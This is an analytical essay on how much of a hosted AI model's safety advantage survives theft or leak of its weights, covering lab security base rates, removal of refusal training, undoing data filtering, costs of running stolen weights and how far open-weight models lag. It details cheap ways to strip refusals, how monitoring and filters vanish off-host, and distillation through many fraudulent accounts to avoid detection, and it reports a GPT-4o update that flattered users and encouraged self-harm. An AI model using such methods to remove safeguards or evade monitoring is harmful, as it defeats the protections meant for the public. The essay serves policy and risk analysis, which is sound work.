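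The other witnesses' answers suggest that theft had not yet mattered much to Chinese progress. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, said leading AI researchers consistently attributed that progress to distillation and access to American chips when they spoke to him. Mahmood had a reason to stress the danger, because he wanted Congress to fund the government's AI standards centre at $50 million to $100 million a year, but his view is common among security specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

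People who have worked at AI companies have made similar statements. Jeffrey Ladish said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that he expected a state had already stolen weights. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then led Palisade Research, which studies dangerous uses of AI. He gave no probability, did not say which company's weights he had in mind, and thought the models of the time were too weak for a theft to be catastrophic. In August 2026, Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* noted that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky had called the measures needed to stop state theft "extreme" and incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly. Anthropic would have to pay for those measures, so his statement is partly a defence of not adopting them, but it is still good evidence that the company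 does not expect to be able to stop a determined state soon.

### Hacking tools from the NSA and CIA

Intelligence agencies also guard files that rival states want. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) both lost control of their hacking tools, and the two losses became public within a year of each other.

From August 2016 to April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools the NSA had used to break into computers. The newest files in its first batch dated from 2013, so someone may have held them for almost three years. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of files about the CIA's hacking tools. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking them. According to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017),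 the two disclosures focused attention on the agencies' practice of keeping software flaws secret for their own use.

The CIA's internal review found that Schulte's unit had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in 2016. The agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks published the files. The reviewers added that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if the thief had quietly passed the data to a foreign state.

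The two agencies had two public losses of hacking tools in 40 agency-years from 2007 to 2026, a crude base rate of 5% per agency per year. With only two events, the 95% range runs from about 0.6% to 18%. The choice of cases matters as much as the small numbers, because these agencies are on the list only because they leaked. Adding three similar agencies without a public loss would lower the rate to 2%. Counting Edward Snowden's removal of NSA documents in 2013 as a third loss would raise the original figure to 7.5%.

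The result is close to the 5% per company derived from the Metaculus forecast, but that is mostly a coincidence. The agencies' figure covers only public leaks. Ladish argued that most state attacks never become public, citing leaked NSA records that list many targets whose break-ins nobody has reported. The rate of private theft from these agencies could be much higher than 5%.

### How long software flaws stay secret

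Another kind of secret is the zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Attackers write programs called exploits to use such flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied how long these flaws survive and how often two parties find the same one.

A private group that researches vulnerabilities gave RAND researchers data on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, 40% of these were still unknown to the public, and the group typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported that a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years. The researchers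 found no type of flaw that reliably lasted longer. Severe flaws and flaws in widely available programs did not become public any faster than others, according to The Intercept (2017).

An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a rate of 1/6.9, or about 14% a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, a quarter of the flaws would be gone after two years and three-quarters after 9.6 years. The real figures are about 1.5 and 9.5 years. The risk was somewhat higher at the start and then fairly steady, so the simple formula works reasonably well here.

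Still, 14% is a poor estimate of the escape rate for weights, because most of these secrets ended for reasons other than theft. Other people found the same flaw by examining the same software, or the software's maker removed the flaw by accident in an update. Nobody can find a model's weights by examining the model from outside. The closest equivalent is another company training a model of similar ability, which shortens the control window without any escape.

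The rate of independent discovery of software flaws is lower. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) put it at 5.7% a year and warned that the figure depends on the time period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, about the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, put the risk at less than 1% over the first 90days, or less than about 4% a year. It also stressed that the data are few and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy care more about rival states finding flaws in secret.

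### Where the comparison with weights holds

Weights, like hacking tools, are files that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The CIA did not notice the theft of its hacking tools for about a year. Both kinds of file attract rival states with time and money. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers stole by breaking into less secure companies on the project and working inwards. AI companies that depend on cloud providers and contractors have a similar weakness.

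Insiders are a danger in both cases. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with access to a leading AI company's secrets were passing information to a rival state in 2024, based roughly on the share of spies among the most important people in the Manhattan Project. With 1,000 such employees, that means five informants. Participants at the January 2025 workshop put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 carefully selected researchers on a US government project at 51%. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, that is about 0.36% per person, close to Dean's assumption. However, an informant who can repeat research ideas from memory may never be able to copy the weights.

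The comparison fails in several ways. Most hacking tools are small, whereas the size of a frontier model makes a copy easier to notice. But size doesn't guarantee that a copy will be noticed. The upper end of the CIA's estimate, 34 terabytes, is several times the 8 terabytes Dean expected for a frontier model at the end of 2026.

A hosted model also has far more users than a secret tool. Millions of strangers send requests to the machines that hold its weights, and an attacker among them can use each request to look for a flaw in the service. Agencies can keep their tools on isolated networks and take them out for particular operations, but a company serving the public cannot do this with its weights.

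In one respect, constantly using a hosted model is less risky than using an agency's hacking tool. The agency has to send the tool to a target's computer, where the target may capture and study it, but the model's users receive only its answers.

Most of the remaining differences suggest that 5% a year is too low for a frontier model in 2026. The agencies have had decades of practice, legal powers to vet their staff and far fewer reasons to connect their secrets to the internet. AI companies guard a larger file with newer security teams, and they make money by keeping it in use.

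## Experiments and cases on what control survives an escape

The discount depends on both how often weights escape and how much harm an escape does. In the earlier example, a model led to ten serious incidents if published and four if hosted, so hosting prevented six. If an escape raises the total to nine, the company still prevents one of those six, and the surviving share is (10 − 9)/(10 − 4), or about 17%. This share depends on how many people can run the escaped copy and what still restricts them.

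### Which controls end at once

Most of a host's controls surround the model and are not part of it, so they don't travel with the weights.

| Control | On the host's service | On a copy someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Every user has to pass them | Gone |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Gone, unless the new holder installs some |
| Monitoring | Connects one user's activity over time | Gone |
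| Bans | Cut off an account | Gone |
| Repairs | Reach every user at once | Never arrive |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | No effect |
| Trained refusals | Stop many harmful requests | Stay until someone removes them |
| Knowledge left out of training | Limits what the model can explain | Stays out until someone puts it back |

For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's largest open-weight model on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, and at another hosting company, which ran the official weights without one. The audit was small and done by one person, and its findings about the model's behaviour need confirmation, but the set-up alone shows that the filter was part of Moonshot's service rather than the weights.

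*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show how open weights limit a developer's ability to fix a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A publisher can release a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and someone who wants dangerous answers has no reason to install it.

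Some protections against biological weapons lie outside the AI company. Firms that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, recommends strengthening this screening. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model or a stolen one, so it reduces the harm in every case, including when the weights are published. This makes the advantage of hosting smaller but doesn't change the fraction of it that survives an escape. A capable model might also help people evade the screening. *ABC-Bench* tests for this ability and recommends that developers restrict it for all users.

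### How cheaply people remove refusals

In July 2026 CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point, published a test by Tech Against Terrorism. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, and his team sent harmful requests about terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They sent each request only once, even if the model refused. Overall, 57% of the answers were full refusals.

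Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that other people had altered to stop refusing. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, and a model that agrees to help may still give bad advice. Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks. Still, the result shows that refusal training was nearly all that had stopped these two models from answering.

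Removing refusals costs little. In 2023, researchers including Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic security employee, spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1%. Hadley cites more recent work that removed refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. He says removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and that nobody had publicly shown whether it is harder with the newest and largest models.

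OpenAI removed the refusals from its gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous they could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that removing them did not reduce the models' abilities. OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, so the experiment shows what a well-equipped group could do, not what a novice could.

After a public leak, most people would not have to alter the model themselves, because one skilled person can do it and share the result. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. According to Hadley, people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

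Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but their defences have mostly done poorly in outside tests. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, cites a review of this work. Developers often claim that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal take more work. A company that expects to keep its weights secret has less reason to invest in such defences than one that plans to publish its weights.

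### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues trained some of the models on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The automatic filter looked for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the documents it had flagged. The filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers then tested the models with questions about biology that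 is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards after training, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A second safeguard reduced this problem, although nothing the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right text may need the model less.

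Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the protection with ten thousand steps of retraining would cost less than $100. One retraining run in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took close to ten hours on an H200, an NVIDIA chip that rents for about $5 an hour. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. Collecting the text could be the harder part, because nobody publishes a ready-made set of teaching material on making biological weapons.

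Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest models got much worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good at predictions about other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

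The largest model needed about three to six times as much computation as one 4.6 times smaller. If the computation kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the knowledge of a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This is a very rough extrapolation, because protein models differ from language models and each result comes from a single training run. It suggests the protection could slow a lone attacker, but would hardly slow a criminal group and would not slow a state. The experiment also measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm.

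The experiments help estimate the surviving share only if developers of hosted models filter their data this way. Casper and colleagues found that developers' published descriptions often lack details such as how much data they removed, and that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss did not work. Companies that sell models to biologists also have a reason to keep the knowledge in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that concentrates the knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove from the version for ordinary users. With either design, a thief who took the ordinary version would get a less dangerous model. Until developers show that they use such methods, it is safer to assume that an escaped model has the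 knowledge.

### What it takes to run the weights

A model stored at four-bit precision takes up half a byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use. These figures give the number of chips needed just to hold a model and the cost of renting them.

| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits | H100 chips to hold it | Rent per hour |
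|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, second-smallest version (2023) | 13 billion | 6.5 GB | 1, or a laptop | $4 |
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 33 GB | 1 | $4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | $28 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $72 |
| A model of the size claimed for Numbat | 14 trillion | 7,000 GB | 88 | $352 |

Real use takes more memory, because the chips must also hold the conversation. An eight-chip server would probably be enough for Kimi K2.5, at $32 an hour or about $23,000 a month. Hobbyists were running the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop within days of the leak. Kimi K2.5 is 77 times as large at the same level of compression.

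Running the model slowly is cheaper. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the model uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, or about 16 gigabytes at four bits each. The rest can stay in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. A server that reads 200 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory could produce at most about 12 tokens a second, enough for one patient user but not for a busy service. Someone with one large server and some expertise could therefore run a trillion-parameter model at home.

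Stronger compression would shrink the file further but reduce the model's quality somewhat. Distillation may be more useful to people with little hardware. Someone who could afford to run the leaked model for a few weeks could use its answers to train a much smaller one that works on a laptop, with no host watching for suspicious traffic. The smaller model would lose some of the original's ability, but it is uncertain how much it would lose in biology, which matters a great deal for lone actors.

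At these prices, money alone would not keep out many determined people, since a day's use of a trillion-parameter model costs less than a laptop. Skill is a bigger obstacle, because an attacker has to spread the model across rented chips and make it run reliably. The chips also usually come from a cloud company that has the attacker's payment details. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai, one of the two organisations that wrote the framework, publishes large open-weight models and so benefits from this conclusion. The cost figures support it more strongly for the very largest models than for those with a trillion parameters.

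Hadley calls size a logistics barrier, which would disappear as soon as someone with the hardware offered a stripped model as a service from a country that tolerated it. Anyone with an account could then use the model without expertise. In the same article, he also describes a stripped frontier model on private hardware as accessible, cheap and simple to use. That description fits small models today, but it would fit a model the size of Kimi K3 only once such a service existed.

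### What the law and watermarks can do

Laws against theft can make a stolen model harder to use, though they do not remove copies from people's computers. In the US, a company can sue people who steal its trade secrets or knowingly receive them, and stealing one for a foreign government is a federal crime. These laws work on people and firms that can be found and have money to lose, such as employees, cloud companies and large model-hosting sites. They did not stop the LLaMA torrent and would be of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

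Reputable hosting companies would probably refuse to serve a stolen model, but they are free to serve a published one, as other companies do with Kimi K3. A lone actor who wanted the stolen model would have to run it themselves or find a criminal service. In this respect a leak is less harmful than publication, provided the developer quickly says the weights are stolen and asks hosts to refuse them, which Mistral did not do.

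Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run stripped models at scale. A cloud company usually knows who is renting its chips but not what they are running on them, so this would work better for firms that offer the model itself as a service. After a leak, these checks could restore some of the lost identity verification and monitoring, but only at companies that cooperated.

A hidden pattern in the weights, like the watermark in Mistral's model, can help a developer trace a copy. Some hosts also mark the text or images their models produce as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model themselves can leave those marks out, and can usually remove the ones that developers build into the weights. Neither kind of mark stops anyone from using the model. A pattern in the weights could still help reveal a private theft if the thief sold or published a model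 based on the stolen one.

### A public leak and a secret theft

API controls are mainly meant to stop people who could not do the harm without the model. For biological weapons, that means individuals and small groups with little training. A public leak gives these people an alternative to the host's service. Hadley notes that a stripped model on private hardware has no account, logs, filters, terms of service or provider that can cut off access, and concludes that it is close to an ideal technology for terrorists. He also gives more weight to people who radicalise themselves than to terrorist organisations.

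Other terrorism researchers, whose work Hadley discusses, argue that AI gives terrorists efficiency more than new abilities, and that terrorists prefer cheap and simple tools. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, but these cases do not show how many of those people would have bothered to run their own model. People with only a passing interest would probably stay on a hosted service, where the controls still work.

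The evidence is clearer for synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Image models are much smaller than frontier language models, so a leaked language model would spread more slowly. But the case shows that people will alter freely available models to do what a host would forbid, and then share the results.

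If a state keeps stolen weights secret, the host's controls still apply to everyone else, so the added harm comes from the state's own use of the model. That harm may be small for biological weapons, because a state with trained scientists and secure laboratories needs the model less than a novice does. It could be much larger for cyberattacks.

A state that secretly holds a copy of the weights may lose control of it. Based on the NSA's and CIA's lost hacking tools, the chance of this is very roughly 5% a year, or about 10% within two years. A delay of almost three years before this second escape, as with the Shadow Brokers' files, would reduce the harm, because by then people might be able to download equally capable models legally.

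A state might also share the weights deliberately. It would need engineers to run the model and might turn to its own AI companies, each of which would hold another copy. Some Chinese companies publish their models, so the stolen model's abilities could end up in a free model even if the original file never left government hands. A private theft would then do almost as much harm as a public leak.

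### When an escape is worse than publishing the model

The surviving share can be negative. The example with ten incidents assumed that the thief gets the version the company would have published. If the thief gets a more dangerous version and the number of incidents rises to 12, the surviving share is (10 − 12)/(10 − 4), or about −33%, which means the company would have done less harm by publishing the safer version.

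The versions without safeguards that developers keep for research and testing may be the ones that escape. Companies and governments also test hosted models with their outer protections turned off. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the leading American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled for a comparison with Kimi K3. Those safeguards operate outside the model, so this does not show that the testers had a version without refusals. Any stolen copy would also lack those outer protections.

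Companies also choose which models to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing gpt-oss-120b. The model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology or cyber even after OpenAI had deliberately trained it to be dangerous, and another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of worst-case testing for open-weight models because anyone can alter them. Theft bypasses these tests and the decision that follows them, and thieves have most reason to take the models a company would refuse to publish.

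In an assessment by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Anyone who stole one of those models in July 2026 would have had a much better hacking tool than any they could legally download.

Publication also gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers. After a secret theft, only the thief can run it without restrictions, and the hosted version's filters may block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack. Hosts can reduce this disadvantage by giving security professionals a less restricted version, as Anthropic does. After a public leak, law-abiding defenders face the legal problem that the Stanford researchers had with LLaMA, while criminals do not. These differences in access matter more for software than for biology,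 where defences such as vaccines take months or years to develop even with a good model.

### Rough estimates of the surviving share

There is no established estimate of how much of hosting's safety advantage survives a leak or theft. One rough method is to divide that advantage among the groups of people the host was stopping, then judge how well each group would still be held back. The percentages in the table are illustrative judgements for biological weapons and a model with about a trillion parameters.

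| Whom the host was stopping | Share of the hosting advantage | Still prevented after a public leak | Still prevented after a secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Organised groups | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| The state that might steal the weights | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 15% | 90% |

The 20% for lone actors after a leak reflects the skill needed to run the model and the likelihood that some people never try. This figure is the least certain in the table. If a criminal service offered the stripped model to anyone with an account, the 20% would fall towards zero and the total would drop to about 1%. For a model so large that few organisations can run it, the 20% could be much higher, at least until someone distilled the model into a smaller one.

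The 90% figure for a secret theft assumes that the state never loses or shares its copy. With a 10% chance that the copy becomes public, the surviving share is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 15%, or about 83%. The actual share would be somewhat higher, because the copy would probably not become public until some time after the theft. If the chance were 50%, for example because the state passed the weights to companies that publish their models, the share would be about 53%.

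A theft by criminals falls between the two. If the criminals sold access, organised groups and states could buy it, and half of the harm from lone actors was still prevented, the surviving share would be about 35%.

The same calculation gives lower figures for cyberattacks. Suppose lone actors account for 20% of the hosting advantage, organised groups for 30%, and a state that steals the weights for 50%. About 6% of the advantage would then survive a public leak, and 50% would survive a secret theft. Whether the thief is likely to be a state therefore affects the discount greatly for biological weapons and less for cyberattacks.

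## How long a hosted model stays ahead of freely available ones

A leak does little additional harm once people can legally download an equally dangerous model. Suppose a hosted model stays ahead of freely available ones for eight months. A thief who publishes its weights after two months gives everyone six months of unrestricted use they would not otherwise have had. Publishing them in the ninth month would add almost nothing, because anyone the host was turning away could already use the free model. Llama 2 ended LLaMA's lead in this way, four and a half months after LLaMA's weights leaked.

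### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best hosted models between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the best hosted model was not significantly better. The open models were about 8 points behind on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of three months.

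The four-month figure uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also thinks the true gap may be wider because the leading hosts don't always release their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.

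The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, evaluated GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai published it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 75% on a public benchmark of real software repairs, against 81% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

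The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of security experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also says the gap in other abilities can't be inferred from these results.

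Later measurements put open models near the slower end of that range.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Best available each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
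| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | Open-weight models generally | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The April figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 look much better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's figure is the better guide because Epoch did not build the model and its index uses more than one test.

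The October figure may also mean that open developers had not yet matched the large advances in hacking that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether they would.

### Catching the best model and reaching a dangerous level

These gaps describe how far open models trail the best hosted model at a given moment. If both improve at the same speed, the gap can stay at four months forever. The control window for a particular danger can still close, because it ends when an open model first reaches the capability level at which that danger begins, even if the best hosted model is far above that level by then.

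Freely available models took about eight and a half months to catch up with GPT-5 on Epoch's public index. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scored 150.0. GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 with 151.6 on 20 April. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, so the best hosted model was still well ahead. But if models had become dangerous at GPT-5's level of ability, that ability would have been freely available from 20 April, and stealing GPT-5's weights after that would have given a thief very little.

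Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher in November 2025. GPT-5 stayed ahead of open models for longer than that because it was still close to the frontier three months after its release, as hosted models had improved little in that time.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the machine-learning engineer Yaroslav Bulatov, shows how far the two measures can diverge on another index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was at 60. A thief who wanted GPT-5.4's general ability could have downloaded GLM-5.2 instead, but no downloadable model matched Fable 5.

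Completing one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish is a more concrete threshold. One of the attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and targets a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.2, published in June, stalled on The Last Ones after about step 11. Kimi K3 then finished it in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That date was three months after GPT-5.5's release.

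Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on that test. A criminal who wanted to attack a badly defended network had a free model that could sometimes do the whole job, but one who needed a new way into Chrome still had good reason to steal a hosted model.

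Success in one attempt out of ten is far from reliable, and the simulated network had no defenders. But someone who can rerun a free model all day may not care much about reliability. GLM-5.3 is a second example. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. That kind of attack no longer requires stolen weights.

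How long a hosted model stays ahead also depends on who can run the free model. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A hosted model may therefore stay ahead for nearly a year for someone limited to a home computer, compared with four to eight months for a group that can rent a server. But other companies offer the large open models as a service, so home users can often use them without owning the hardware to run them.

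### What is known about biology

The gap in biology matters most for the running example, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for biology comparable to Epoch's four months. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, could produce one. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years and includes a Bio Capabilities Index built the same way as Epoch's. The announcement of the dashboard does not give a gap between open and closed models.

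SecureBio says in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that closed models are only about four months ahead, but this appears to be the figure for models in general, applied to biology. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, made a more direct comparison and found GLM-5.2 a few months behind hosted models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

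Using general ability as a substitute gives inconsistent answers. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Either model could reasonably mark the start of the biological danger.

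On Epoch AI's index, however, an open model from Alibaba passed Opus 4 in July 2025, two months after Opus 4 came out. OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead for more than nine months, until Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. Some of this difference is noise, since the uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap. The rest shows that a general index is a poor guide to when open models reach a given level of biological capability. If Alibaba's model had really matched Opus 4 in biology, Anthropic's safeguards would have had about two months to prevent harm that people could not have caused with a free model.

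Hosted models have since moved further ahead of the experts. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and measured 52% on the virology test, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. The test measures knowledge and does not show whether a novice could make a weapon. The developer of a model called Beam ran a small trial closer to that question, in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus, without doing any laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives mean scores of 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 for the Beam group, but one outlier had a large effect, and the developer concluded only that neither model gives novices material help.

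If that result holds up, freely available models did not yet offer dangerous help with biological weapons in late 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, which puts it close to the best hosted models in general ability. Either Kimi K3 is weaker in biology than in general ability, or the danger begins at a level that hosted models had only recently reached, if at all. But the result can't support a much firmer conclusion, because it comes from a small trial by a company that was about to release a model and had an interest in a reassuring answer.

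Once an open model reaches the dangerous level, its own safeguards will probably not extend the period in which hosting provides protection. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of them, while the most cautious model refused nearly all. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

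An estimate for biological capabilities therefore has to start from the gap in general capabilities and allow for more uncertainty. Four to eight months is a reasonable central range, but the gap could be anywhere from two months to well over a year.

### Copying a model through its API

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, can shorten a hosted model's lead over freely available ones without anyone stealing its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba faces a similar allegation involving 28.8 million queries. In September 2026, US agencies issued an advisory about distillation.

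Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach in a few weeks, so the copying is hard to spot one account at a time. The total is still large enough to matter. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, about 50 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to teach their filtered models the biology they had missed.

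It is harder to show how much ability the copying transfers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. GPT-5.5 had been public for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a six-month-old model, so if Z.ai did copy GPT-5.5, much of GPT-5.5's ability did not transfer.

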